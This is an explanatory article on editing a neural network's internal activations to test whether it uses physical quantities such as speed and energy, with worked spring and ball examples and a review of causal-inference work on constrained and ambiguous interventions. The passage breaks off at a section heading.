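# Editing a neural network's internal physical state when physical variables constrain each other

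## Physical states inside networks and what it means to edit them

Neural networks are functions built from layers of simple arithmetic, with weights that come from training on examples. They can learn to predict how physical things move. Some take in coordinates and return the coordinates a moment later, while others take in video frames and generate the frames that follow. Between input and output, a network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can change some of them partway through a run and then let the network continue. This tests whether the network relies on a physical quantity. If the prediction depends on a speed the network has computed, writing a different speed into the activations should produce a different motion. The test is harder to design and interpret when quantities constrain each other. Nobody can change a ball's energy while holding its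 mass, height and speed fixed, but a researcher can attempt that change when editing a network's activations.

### Physical states and the quantities in them

A network might take the last few heights of a ball thrown straight up and predict the next height. The latest height alone isn't enough, because a ball 2 metres up may be rising or falling. Two heights a tenth of a second apart, 1.7 and 2.0 metres, give an upward speed of roughly 3 metres per second, and gravity then determines the rest of the flight. The same problem arises with video. Speed is a rate of change of position, as Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, so a network has to work it out from several frames.

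Durham University's *The Hamiltonian formalism*, a chapter of lecture notes, defines a system's state at an instant as enough data to determine everything the system does afterwards. For a particle on a line, position and velocity suffice, and every pair of values is a possible starting state. The University at Buffalo's *Phase Space (again)* likewise treats positions and momenta as independent coordinates connected only by the equation of motion. That equation limits where a particle can be next, given its current position and speed, but a particle at 2 metres can have any speed. Goshen College's *Space and Time* quotes the physicists Landau and Lifshitz on how coordinates and velocities together determine later motion, and adds that chaotic systems, such as two connected pendulums, challenge this idea.

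Position and velocity are only one way to describe a physical state. Momentum can replace velocity, and for the thrown ball, total energy can too, if the description also records whether the ball is going up or down. In any description, the primitive coordinates are the quantities an experimenter can set one at a time, and derived quantities are calculated from them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, simulate two discs that move and collide in a closed arena. The state consists of eight numbers: a horizontal and a vertical position and velocity for each disc. The distance between the discs and their relative velocity are derived. Raising one disc's horizontal velocity leaves the other seven numbers unchanged at that instant, but it immediately changes the relative velocity and, in general, the kinetic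 energy.

### Reading a quantity with a probe

Liu and Chen's network carries information about the two discs forward in a hidden state of 192 unlabeled numbers. A probe is the usual tool for finding a quantity in such a state. In the standard account, given in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), researchers run the trained network on many inputs for which the quantity is known, record the activations at one layer, and fit a second, usually much simpler model to predict the quantity from them. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Its weights define a direction in activation space, and its prediction rises as the activations move in that direction. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the quantity is decodable.

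The usual score for such a probe is R², the share of the quantity's variation that the probe accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{true} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{true} - \text{mean})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always answers with the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports probe scores for two networks that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In one network, IRIS, the best linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored 0.85, which leaves a typical error of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. A probe for ball position in Pong scored 0.97. In the early layers of the other network, DIAMOND, scores for Breakout fell as low as −1.45.

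Information can be present even when a linear probe scores low. The ball is visible in raw screen pixels, yet a linear probe on them scored −1.31. At one late layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe scored −0.27, while a small neural network used as the probe scored 0.91. A linear probe measures whether a weighted sum of the activations can recover a quantity, and some quantities are encoded in a more complicated form. For example, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found that large video encoders spread a toy ball's direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, in a ring-shaped arrangement.

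High scores need checking too, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns. Kneifl and colleagues probed three video generators on simulated rolling, colliding and flying balls, and tested each probe only on videos not used to fit it. When they shuffled the labels among the videos, the average R² dropped to −0.056. They also fitted the same kind of probe to the networks' input. For gravity, probes on the activations scored at least 0.40 higher than probes on the input, even at the cleanest input measured, so the networks had made gravity easier for a probe to read.

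### Decodable and causally used

A good probe shows that a quantity can be read from a network's internal state, but not that the network's computation depends on it. Belinkov counts this among the main limitations of probing, because experimenters fit the probe after the network has finished training, and the procedure does not test how the network arrives at its output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can decode information from a text network that the network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in one of these networks with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on an equally large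 set with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. But in synthetic tests, the networks also encoded properties that the researchers had added to the examples as random noise.

A network that represents a pendulum's angle and angular velocity has all it needs to predict the next state. Energy is a function of those two variables, so it may be perfectly decodable even if the network doesn't use it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained such a network, decoded energy from it with an R² of 1.00, and found that overwriting the decoded value left the predicted next state essentially unchanged.

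The claim that a network "represents" a quantity can therefore mean several things. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. A quantity is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on data like the data used for fitting, and strongly decodable if the same probe stays accurate after the experimenter changes the part of the input that the quantity depends on. It is steerable if editing the activations to change the probe's reading changes the output as a real change in the input would. In the paper's robot controller, a probe read how much of a task remained with an R² of 0.95. The reading hardly changed when the instruction named a different object, which suggests that the probe relied on the camera image alone. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not produce actions from a later stage of the task. Only this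 last test is evidence about whether the controller uses what the probe reads to choose its actions, because it changes the activations and leaves the input alone.

### Three basic edits

Suppose a probe reads the thrown ball's upward speed from the network's activations as 3 metres per second, and the experimenter wants the network to continue as if the speed were 5.

The simplest way to edit the state is steering, which adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations until the probe's output is 5. Steering needs only the probe and lets the experimenter make the edit as large as they like, which is both useful and risky. Zhang steered IRIS this way and found that larger edits changed the predictions more. Zhang measured only the amount of change, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit specified.

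Alternatively, the experimenter can take the value from a second run, the donor, in which a ball rises at 5 metres per second. They measure the component of the donor's activations along the speed direction, give the edited run the same component, and leave everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. Liao and Cao use this method in their pendulum test and repeat the swap along a random direction as a specificity control, a comparison edit that should not have the intended effect. A value taken from a donor at least occurs naturally, although its combination with the rest of the edited run's activations may not.

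Another method needs no probe and copies a whole activation from the donor, such as everything at one layer or at one position in that layer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure for language models in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the first of two inputs that differ in some key respect and saves its activations, then runs the second and overwrites the chosen activations with the saved ones. The output is typically somewhere between what the two inputs would produce on their own.

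Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a positive result from copying activations concerns whatever differs between the two inputs. If the donor's ball is both faster and higher, the result doesn't show which difference mattered. If all later computation passes through the copied layer, copying the whole layer just reproduces the donor's prediction. The cleanest donor is a run on the same ball with only the speed changed. Its activations are the native counterfactual, meaning those the network itself computes when the changed state arrives through the input, and they serve as a target for the other edits.

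### Edits that describe no possible ball

The aim of a speed edit is clear, because a ball at 2 metres can have any speed. The aim of an energy edit is less clear, because energy depends on both height and speed. A 1-kilogram ball at a height of 2 metres, moving at 3 metres per second, has 4.5 joules of kinetic energy (half the mass times the speed squared) and about 19.6 joules of potential energy (mass times gravitational acceleration times height), or about 24.1 joules in total. If we replace the energy component with that of a donor whose ball has 40 joules, and the height and speed components don't change, the activations represent a physically impossible ball. A 1-kilogram ball with 40 joules could be at 2 metres with a speed of about 6.4 metres per second, at about 3.6 metres with a speed of 3 metres per second, or in any of infinitely many other combinations of height and speed, and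 the edit doesn't determine which.

The speed edit can indirectly cause the same problem. A ball at 2 metres with a speed of 5 metres per second has about 32.1 joules of energy. If the activations also encode energy, and the edit has left it at 24.1 joules, they are just as inconsistent.

If a network computes the next height from height and speed alone, the contradiction would not affect its result. A network that uses all three quantities would be computing from a combination that never occurred in training. If height, speed and energy are plotted on three axes, every possible state of a 1-kilogram ball lies on a curved sheet, because height and speed determine the energy. The energy edit moves a point off this sheet.

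Natural inputs produce only a small, often curved subset of all possible lists of 192 activation values. This subset is called the activation manifold, and everything outside it is off-manifold. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven days lie in order around a loop. When they moved the activations in a straight line from one day to another, the path crossed the empty middle of the loop, and the model's answer jumped between days that are not neighbours. On some paths in their tests, unrelated words became more likely than any valid answer. When they moved the activations around the loop instead, the answer passed smoothly through the days in between.

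Replacing a value with one from a donor run can still produce an unnatural combination, even though both runs are natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a flat disc in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Combining the east-west coordinate of the disc's easternmost point with the north-south coordinate of its northernmost point gives a point about 1.4 radii from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that every shape has this problem except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, which is the only shape where each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others.

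Later layers were trained only on activations on or near the manifold. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its account of steering on the assumption that the rest of the network handles activations less reliably the further a push moves them from the manifold. Some departures do no harm, because later layers may not respond to them. But Grant and colleagues observe that causal tests on networks generally assume that the edited activations are realistic, often without a check. Edited activations can be unrealistic even when the intended state is physically possible. For example, a straight push may aim for a ball 2 metres up and rising at 5 metres per second, yet land on activations that no ball would produce.

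Anyone who edits a decoded quantity therefore has to decide which full state the edit should produce. An energy of 40 joules could mean a faster ball, a higher one, or some mixture of the two. If the prediction then stays the same or goes wrong, the network may not use energy to make it, or it may use energy but the edit may have produced activations that don't correspond to any possible state of the ball.

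## Which physical quantities can change alone and which cannot

A mass on a spring raises the same difficulty as the thrown ball, with easier numbers. Let the mass and the spring's stiffness both equal 1, and let x be the distance from the rest position and p the momentum. The total energy is then

$$E = \frac{x^2 + p^2}{2}$$

The x² term is the energy stored in the spring, and the p² term is kinetic energy. If the mass starts at x = 1 and p = 1, then E = 1. States with the same energy form a circle around the origin on a plane with axes x and p. The circle's radius is √(2E), which is about 1.414 when E = 1.

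### Possible and impossible requests

An edit can raise the momentum to 1.2 without changing the position. Both contribute to the energy, but they are independent at an instant. A sharp blow with a force of 200, lasting a thousandth of a time unit, adds 0.2 to the momentum while the mass moves only about 0.001. The new state is x = 1 and p = 1.2, and the energy rises to 1.22 because the blow does work on the mass.

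The position has to change only if the experimenter also wants the energy to stay at 1. Then x² must equal 2 − 1.44 = 0.56, which puts the mass 0.748 from the rest position, on either side. For p = 1.5, x² would have to be −0.25, so no state with that momentum has an energy of 1. A change in position can offset a change in momentum here because the spring's energy depends on position. A free particle, with no spring or gravity acting on it, has only kinetic energy, so changing its position does not affect its energy. At a fixed energy, its momentum can reverse but cannot grow or shrink.

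Setting a new energy has the opposite problem. If E is set to 2, then x² + p² = 4, and every point on a circle of radius 2 has that energy. The mass could be momentarily still at x = 2, passing through the rest position with p = 2, or at any other point on the circle. The experimenter needs a further rule to pick one state.

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, work through the same geometry for a point on a plane. To give the point a new horizontal coordinate, one can slide it sideways, slide it along the ray from the origin, or rotate it around the origin. Rotation works only if the new coordinate is smaller than the point's distance from the origin. On the spring's plane, rotating a state means holding its energy fixed, so "set the momentum" has at least three readings:

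| Held fixed | Request p = 1.2 | Request p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | x = 1, E = 1.22 | x = 1, E = 1.625 |
| Ratio of x to p | x = 1.2, E = 1.44 | x = 1.5, E = 2.25 |
| Energy | x = ±0.748, E = 1 | no state |

### The condition on a small change

The general form covers any number of variables. Collect everything in the description into a list s, here (x, p, E), and write the relation between them as c(s) = 0. For the spring, c(s) = E − (x² + p²)/2. If s satisfies the relation, a small change ds preserves it, to first order, when

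$$\nabla c \cdot ds = 0$$

The gradient ∇c lists how fast c changes with each variable, and the dot product adds up the effects of all the changes. For the spring, the condition becomes dE = x dx + p dp, which at x = 1 and p = 1 is dE = dx + dp. The energy cannot change alone, because if dx = dp = 0, then dE = 0. The momentum can change while the position stays fixed, provided the energy changes by the same amount as the momentum. When several relations hold, each adds a condition, and ds must satisfy all of them.

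The condition is exact only for vanishingly small changes. If the momentum rises by 0.2 at fixed energy, the mass must move to x = 0.748, but the condition dx = −dp gives x = 0.8, where the energy would be 1.04. The condition can also appear to permit a change that is impossible. For a mass at x = 1 with no momentum, adding any nonzero momentum p raises the energy by p²/2 if the position stays fixed. Yet the condition there is dE = dx, which appears to let the momentum change while position and energy both stay fixed. An edit of realistic size therefore has to satisfy the constraint c(s) = 0 itself.

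### Five ties between variables

Variables can be tied together for five reasons. Definitions and geometry prevent some variables from changing alone at a single instant. Conservation laws and agreement with the observed past restrict sequences of states, so whether they rule out a change depends on what the edit means. A correlation in the training data doesn't prevent either variable from changing alone.

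Energy is tied to position and momentum by definition. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) make the same point about quantities that researchers build by adding up components, such as calorie intake. The link between the total and its parts is not causal, so no experiment can break it. Stiffening the spring changes the energy at a given position and momentum (to 1.5 with a stiffness of 2), but the definition still holds because stiffness is also part of it. The experimenter has replaced the spring with a different one. *Reconciling Causality and Non-Equilibrium Thermodynamics with Hamiltonian Causal Models* (2026) describes interventions of this type, which change the Hamiltonian (the function that gives a system's energy in each state) but never the equations of motion.

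A pendulum has a geometric constraint. Suppose its bob is on a rod of length 1, at 0.6 to the right of the pivot and 0.8 below it. Moving the bob to 0.7 on the right requires raising it to 0.714 below the pivot. Its velocity must be at right angles to the rod, so a rightward speed of 1 at the original position requires an upward speed of 0.75. Neither the horizontal position nor the horizontal velocity can change alone. Describing the pendulum by the rod's angle and angular velocity removes the constraint, because each can change without the other. A geometric constraint is weaker than a definitional one in that violating it can still describe a possible object. A bob at 0.7 to the right and 0.8 below could be on a rod of length 1.06 or on no rod. But a spring with x = 1, p = 1 and E = 2 is a contradiction unless its mass or stiffness changes.

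Conservation laws constrain how a state changes over time. An isolated spring keeps its energy, so it stays on the circle where it started, but at x = 1 it can start with any momentum. The blow that raised the energy to 1.22 did not violate conservation, because the spring was not isolated during the blow. Afterwards the energy stays at 1.22. The same applies to momentum in collisions. *Classical and Quantum Causal Interventions* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2018) uses the example of two point particles of equal mass that exchange momenta when they collide head-on. Particles with momenta of 3 and −1 leave with −1 and 3. If an edit raises the 3 to 5 before they meet, they should leave with −1 and 5. The edit raises the total from 2 to 4, as a push from outside would, so the network should predict a total of 4 after the collision, not 2.

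The effect of an edit depends on how long it lasts. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, note that an intervention on a changing system can set a value at one moment or hold it there, and they choose to hold it for all time. If an experimenter sets the spring's momentum to 1.2 once, the mass keeps oscillating, now with an amplitude of 1.56. If the experimenter holds the momentum at 1.2, the mass moves away at a constant speed forever and its energy grows without limit. Someone who overwrites the momentum at every step of a rollout, a prediction in which the network takes its own output as its next input, is asking the network to predict this unbounded motion.

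When a network works out speed from several frames, an edit to the speed can conflict with the earlier frames. The thrown ball was at 1.7 metres a tenth of a second before it reached 2.0. If it had been rising at 5 metres per second all along, it would have been at about 1.5 metres in the earlier frame. Whether the speed can still be edited to 5 depends on what the edit is meant to represent. If the ball receives a kick at this moment, its past can stay as it was. Milburn and Shrapnel describe interventions this way, as a cut in the link between a system's earlier and later states. If the ball was always faster, the earlier height has to change along with the speed. A donor run usually represents this second case, because the network can only compute a speed of 5 from its input if the ball is lower in the earlier frame. The donor therefore differs from the original run in its history as well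 as its speed, even if both balls are now at the same height.

A correlation that comes from how the training set was built can look like a physical law, and the two cannot be told apart from the data alone. Suppose every spring in the training set started with an energy of 1. Then whenever x = 1, the momentum is 1 or −1, and a probe could read the size of the momentum from the position. The state x = 1, p = 1.2 never occurs in the data, but it is physically possible, and an experimenter may ask for it. Similarly, the training data may always show a robot arm beside the block it moves, even though the two can be apart. An edit that separates such variables can still fail, because the network was never trained on the combination, and its activations may be off-manifold.

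### What counts as alone depends on the description

In the pendulum example, changing the coordinates removed a constraint. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, also changes coordinates, but for two particles on a line whose positions are unrelated. He replaces the positions with two variables that mix them. C is twice the first position plus the second, and D is the first position plus twice the second. Anyone who knows C and D can recover the positions, so the new description loses no information.

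If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so changing one position changes both mixed variables. Changing one mixed variable alone also changes both positions. For example, raising C to 10 while keeping D at 8 moves the particles to 4 and 2. If the original positions vary independently with equal variance, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

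Spirtes considers a physical argument that the particles' positions are the right description. The particles are in different places, so changing C alone would mean adjusting both at the same moment, each by an amount that depends on the other, faster than any signal could travel between them. He doesn't think this settles the matter in general, because many properties that researchers study, such as psychological traits, have no separate locations.

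The spring's position x and momentum p both belong to one mass, whose state could equally well be described by its energy and an angle around the circle that x and p trace. Position and momentum would then be derived from energy and angle. Doubling the energy at a fixed angle multiplies both x and p by 1.414. A network might compute with either description, so "change the energy alone" has a meaning only after the experimenter has specified the other variables that describe the state.

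### Ambiguous manipulations

The request for E = 2 raises a problem that philosophers of causation have studied in medicine. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) imagine researchers who find a link between total cholesterol and heart disease without knowing that the total combines two kinds. In the example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Each is either low or high, and the total is medium when one is high and the other is low.

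Total cholesterol can therefore be set to medium in two ways. With high HDL and low LDL, the probability of heart disease is 10 percent. With low HDL and high LDL, it is 80 percent. Spirtes and Scheines's figures imply a probability of about 48 percent in the population as a whole, so setting the total to medium, even exactly, could prevent a lot of disease or cause a lot of it. They call such a manipulation ambiguous because the variable's value doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that have the causal effect.

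They list several honest answers to what a medium total cholesterol does. A researcher can report the whole range of possible effects, put prior probabilities on the different ways of reaching the total, or reply "can't tell". Reporting one possible result as the effect is misleading, and they point out that a randomised trial would do this. If the trial used a drug that mainly raises HDL, its results would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could do the opposite. An experiment that edits energy in activations carries the same risk, because a clean, repeatable result may reflect the particular mixture of position and momentum that the edit happened to produce.

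The ambiguity also depends on the outcome. Spirtes and Scheines change the example so that both routes to a medium total give a 30 percent chance of heart disease. The effect on heart disease is now determinate, while the effect on another illness that depends only on HDL still isn't. The spring behaves similarly. Take three states with E = 2 and let a tenth of a time unit pass:

| State after the edit | Position 0.1 time units later | Greatest distance ever reached |
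|---|---|---|
| x = 2, p = 0 | 1.99 | 2 |
| x = 0, p = 2 | 0.20 | 2 |
| x = 0, p = −2 | −0.20 | 2 |

Editing the energy determines how far the mass will swing but not where it will be next. Networks that predict the next state must output that next position, which the edit leaves ambiguous.

In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso argue that whether a variable is ill-defined depends on which other variables are in the set. Total cholesterol is ill-defined in a set that includes heart disease, but well-defined in a set that contains only itself and dairy consumption, which raises it through LDL. They also show that a standard method for finding causes can give wrong results when the set includes an ill-defined variable. If HDL and LDL vary independently and each causes a different disease, the method's output will wrongly show the two diseases as causes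 of total cholesterol.

Tsao and colleagues give the ambiguity a formula for linear systems. Suppose the outcome changes by βⱼ for each unit of component j, and the experimenter's method moves that component by dⱼ for each unit of the total. The effect of raising the total by one unit is

$$\sum_j \beta_j d_j$$

If one component lowers the outcome by 1 per unit and another raises it by 2, the effect of raising the total by 1 is −1 when the method changes only the first, 2 when it changes only the second, and 0.5 when it splits the change equally. The ambiguity disappears if both components have the same effect per unit. Otherwise, they argue, every causal claim about a total assumes some rule for setting its components, usually without stating it. They also reject waiting for cases in which the total already has the right value, because this is sampling, and anything else that varies with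 the total in the data may produce the difference. Choosing a donor run only because its energy is 2 risks the same error.

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to specify how each intervention on a total changes its components. If people's diets differ little in their effects on LDL and HDL, replacing the two with their total adds less error to the model's predictions. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that, in everyday discussions, the effects of summary variables such as averages often depend heavily on how somebody changes them, so even a weak consistency condition may be hard to find. This is less of a concern for the spring, because it has few components and the equation relating them is known.

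### Causal models for laws without a direction

Structural causal models are the standard formal tool for reasoning about interventions. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes. To intervene on a variable, the modeller replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Blom and colleagues show why this fails for the ideal gas law. In a container of fixed volume V, the pressure P and temperature T of N gas particles satisfy PV = NkT, where k is a constant. To predict the effect of setting the temperature, the model needs an equation that computes pressure from temperature. It also needs one that computes temperature from pressure, to predict the effect of setting the pressure, so the law appears twice. Setting both variables at once removes both equations, and the model then allows any pair of values, including pairs that violate the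 law. An edit that writes x = 1, p = 1 and E = 2 into a network's activations is the same kind of mistake.

Their alternative, the causal constraints model, stores the law once. Each constraint consists of a function, the constant it must equal, and a list of the interventions under which it remains active. The gas law is active under all interventions, so setting incompatible values leaves the model with no solution. Other constraints hold only under some interventions. In their main example, an enzyme exists partly free and partly bound to another molecule, and the sum of the two amounts keeps its initial value unless the experimenter sets one of them. Blom and colleagues developed the method mainly for systems that settle into equilibrium, which a frictionless spring never does, but the same way of tracking constraints works for the spring. The definition of energy is active under every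 edit, while the constraint that the spring keeps its original energy lapses when an edit changes x or p without a compensating change.

A "no solution" result means that the requested change contradicts a constraint, but the experimenter still has to fix the request. Beckers and colleagues add an operation for this, called disconnecting a variable. In one of their examples, a model contains the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and outside conditions set the Celsius value to 35. Setting Fahrenheit to 104 then has no solution, because 35 degrees Celsius is 95 degrees Fahrenheit. If the modeller first disconnects Celsius from the equation that sets it to 35, the constraint between the two scales makes it 40, and the model predicts heatstroke.

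Overwriting a network's energy component while keeping everything else fixed is like setting Fahrenheit while Celsius is still connected and so cannot adjust to match. For the spring, an experimenter who wants E = 2 can disconnect the position, which gives x = ±1.732 with p still at 1, or disconnect the momentum, which gives p = ±1.732 with x still at 1. Disconnecting both allows every point on the circle where E = 2. Beckers and colleagues call the corresponding case with cholesterol an "ambiguous intervention", a term they take from Spirtes and Scheines.

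*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, 2026) makes this choice part of the intervention. An intervention on a symmetric law must name both the variable that the experimenter sets and the variable to solve for. In Kalinin's view, the models of Blom and colleagues can show whether a constraint holds but don't turn it into an equation that yields the missing value. With the spring's energy held at 1, setting p and solving for x gives x = √(2 − p²) on the positive side. The method works only where the constrained quantity, here the energy, changes to first order with the variable being solved for. At x = 1, the energy does change this way with position. At x = 0 it does not, and the momentum is already at its maximum of 1.414, so no change in position could keep the energy at 1 if the momentum increased.

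Kalinin discusses an older objection from Judea Pearl, the main architect of structural causal models, that equilibrium laws need no special treatment because a more detailed model with ordinary causes and effects will reproduce them. Kalinin accepts this for the gas law and identifies the more detailed model with the differential equations that describe how a gas approaches equilibrium. The spring is simpler, because a model that leaves out E and keeps only x and p, with their equations of motion, can't produce a contradiction. But if a researcher finds an energy direction in a network's activations, leaving E out of the causal model doesn't remove that direction from the network.

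## Choosing the state the edit should produce

An experimenter who wants to raise the spring's energy from 1 to 2, starting at x = 1 and p = 1, can choose any state on a circle of radius 2. The chosen state, called the target state, is the full physical state that the edit should replace the original with. Several rules for choosing it are reasonable, and they lead to very different motions.

### Rules for reaching an energy of 2

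Without an edit, the mass would be at 1.09 after a tenth of a time unit. With an energy of 2, the correct answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Target state | Position 0.1 time units later |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the position | x = 1, p = 1.732 | 1.17 |
| Hold the momentum | x = 1.732, p = 1 | 1.82 |
| Move to the nearest state | x = 1.414, p = 1.414 | 1.55 |
| Change the past: add a push at the start | x = 0, p = 2 | 0.20 |
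| Change the past: release from further out | x = 1.414, p = 1.414 | 1.55 |
| Average all states with E = 2 | x = 0, p = 0 | 0 |

Holding the position fixed is the easiest choice to picture. A blow adds 0.732 to the momentum before the mass has time to move, and the earlier motion is unchanged. This suits questions about what happens next, and networks that take earlier frames as input, because those frames remain accurate. The main objection is that a request for more energy gives no reason to hold the position instead of the momentum. The rule is also incomplete. Since p = −1.732 gives the same energy, the experimenter has to specify that the mass keeps moving in the same direction.

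Holding the momentum fixed means the mass's position jumps instantly from 1 to 1.732. Producing that jump would take two blows, a very hard one outward and another to slow the mass down again. The target is still a valid state for a network that takes position and momentum as input, but it causes a problem for a network that takes a series of positions. The mass was at 0.895 a tenth of a time unit earlier, so the frames imply a speed of about 8.4, while the target speed is 1.

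Someone with no reason to hold either variable can move to the nearest state with the right energy. On a plot of x against p, that state is 0.586 away, compared with 0.732 for either of the targets above. But this distance adds a length to a momentum, so it depends on the units. A scale factor a makes the choice explicit:

$$d^2 = a^2(\Delta x)^2 + (\Delta p)^2$$

With a = 1, the nearest state is (1.414, 1.414). If the experimenter records positions in a unit half as long, a becomes 2 and the nearest state becomes (1.11, 1.66). As a grows, the nearest state approaches the one that keeps the position fixed, and as a shrinks to zero, it approaches the one that keeps the momentum fixed. The result also depends on the type of distance. If we add up the absolute changes instead of their squares, with a = 1, the two states that keep one variable fixed tie as the nearest. The nearest-state rule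 is useful for keeping an edit small, but the result has no physical meaning until someone justifies the choice of scale.

The rule that changes the past requires a specified history. Suppose the mass started from rest at x = 1.414 and reached x = 1, p = 1 after seven-eighths of a full swing. An isolated spring keeps its energy, so a present energy of 2 requires a starting energy of 2. If the mass starts at 1.414 with an outward push of 1.414, it arrives at (0, 2). With an inward push of the same size, it arrives at (2, 0). If it starts from rest at x = 2, it arrives at (1.414, 1.414). Each of these histories obeys the laws of motion throughout, so the rule suits questions about how a different energy could have come about. However, many such histories exist, and the present energy provides no basis for choosing among them.

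The wider release arrives at the nearest state only because this spring's motion turns every point on the plot through the same angle. The distance between two states therefore never changes, and the nearest starting state leads to the nearest present state. This stops being true when a = 2. The nearest starting states are then (1.89, 0.67) and (1.89, −0.67), which lead to (0.86, 1.80) and (1.80, 0.86), but the nearest present state by the same distance measure is (1.11, 1.66). So an experimenter who asks for the smallest change has to say at what time they measure it.

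Averaging states with the same energy to cancel out everything else always produces a state with too little energy, because the average of different points on a circle lies inside the circle. Every state on the circle has an opposite, so averaging all the states with E = 2 gives a motionless mass at the rest position, which has no energy. Averaging only the two states with p = 1 and E = 2 gives x = 0, p = 1, which has an energy of 0.5. The experimenter can instead run the network on many states with E = 2, one at a time, and report the whole spread of predictions. Reporting only the average prediction would be no better, because for this spring it is also 0.

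### Breaking a law or changing the past

These rules reflect an old disagreement about statements of the form "if this had been different". *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) describes it as a dilemma. In a deterministic world, the laws and the starting conditions fix everything that happens, so an event could have been different only if something violated the laws or the starting conditions were different.

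An interventional counterfactual keeps the past and breaks a law locally, which the philosopher David Lewis called a small miracle. Interventions in structural causal models work this way. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every law and changes the earlier conditions instead. The blow to the spring is interventional because the equations for an isolated spring don't include it, and the wider release is backtracking.

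Von Kügelgen and colleagues show the difference between intervening and backtracking with three variables. X equals a background value, Y equals X plus a second background value, and Z equals X plus Y plus a third. If the observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, the background values must be 1, 1 and −1. Suppose we want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3. Intervening sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, so Z is 3. Backtracking instead traces the change in Y to different background values, and Z depends on which ones changed. If Y's background value was higher by 1, Z is again 3. If X's was higher by 1, Z is 4, because X also affects Z directly. If each was higher by a half, Z is 3.5.

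To choose among these, von Kügelgen and colleagues require a measure of how close one set of background values is to another. In their example, the expected value of X is

$$1 + \frac{r}{1+r}$$

where r compares how readily the background values of X and Y can change. If they change equally readily, r = 1 and X is 1.5. If X hardly ever changes, r is near 0 and X stays near 1. This is the spring's scale problem again, one step further back in time.

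*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to images. The method uses a generative network for each variable, converts the observed values into background values, and searches for the background values closest to these that satisfy the request. In one test on handwritten digits, thicker strokes also tend to be brighter. Requesting a brighter digit therefore makes it thicker as well, whereas an interventional edit would have left its thickness alone. Background values that don't influence the requested variable stay unchanged, because changing them would add distance without helping to satisfy the request.

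An observation often doesn't reveal the whole past. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) starts from all the background values that could have produced the observation, weighted by probability, and moves each to the nearest one that satisfies the request. Suppose an experimenter knows only that the spring is at x = 1 with an energy of 1, so its momentum could be 1 or −1. With equal scales, the paper's basic method would give two targets, (1.414, 1.414) and (1.414, −1.414), and keep their probabilities instead of averaging them into one state. The paper describes the preference for the smallest movement as a modelling choice, since keeping the laws doesn't by itself imply it.

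### Which reading fits an edit

Liu and colleagues give an example in which both readings are reasonable. A stop signal halts two production lines, A and B. If line A had kept running, would line B have kept running too? The answer is no if line A kept running because somebody overrode it, since the stop signal would still have halted line B. The answer is yes if line A kept running because there was no stop signal.

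Psychological experiments reviewed by von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that people switch between the backtracking and interventional readings. They tend to backtrack when asked what caused the imagined change, and mostly don't when asked about its effects. Editing a network partway through its run is a way of asking about effects, so the interventional reading is usually the natural one. A donor run with a different history is a backtracking change.

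Backtracking can't always show what causes what. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that models whose variables respond in the same way to the background values have the same backtracking counterfactuals, whatever the causal arrows between the variables. If X always equals Y, for example, the backtracking counterfactuals are the same whether X causes Y, Y causes X or something else causes both. Donors that differ from the original run in several quantities at once have a similar problem.

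Interventions have the opposite weakness, since they can produce situations that would never arise otherwise. In three simulated systems, Liu and colleagues measured the share of interventional outcomes that the unaltered mechanisms could also have produced, and found 100, 88 and 0 percent. In the spring example, an undisturbed mass could pass through the state (1, 1.732), but not after the positions recorded in the earlier frames.

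The contradictory request for x = 1, p = 1 and E = 2 cannot be met under either reading. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that backtracking has no solution when a request conflicts with the laws, and an interventional energy edit still has to change the position or the momentum.

### Staying close to the data

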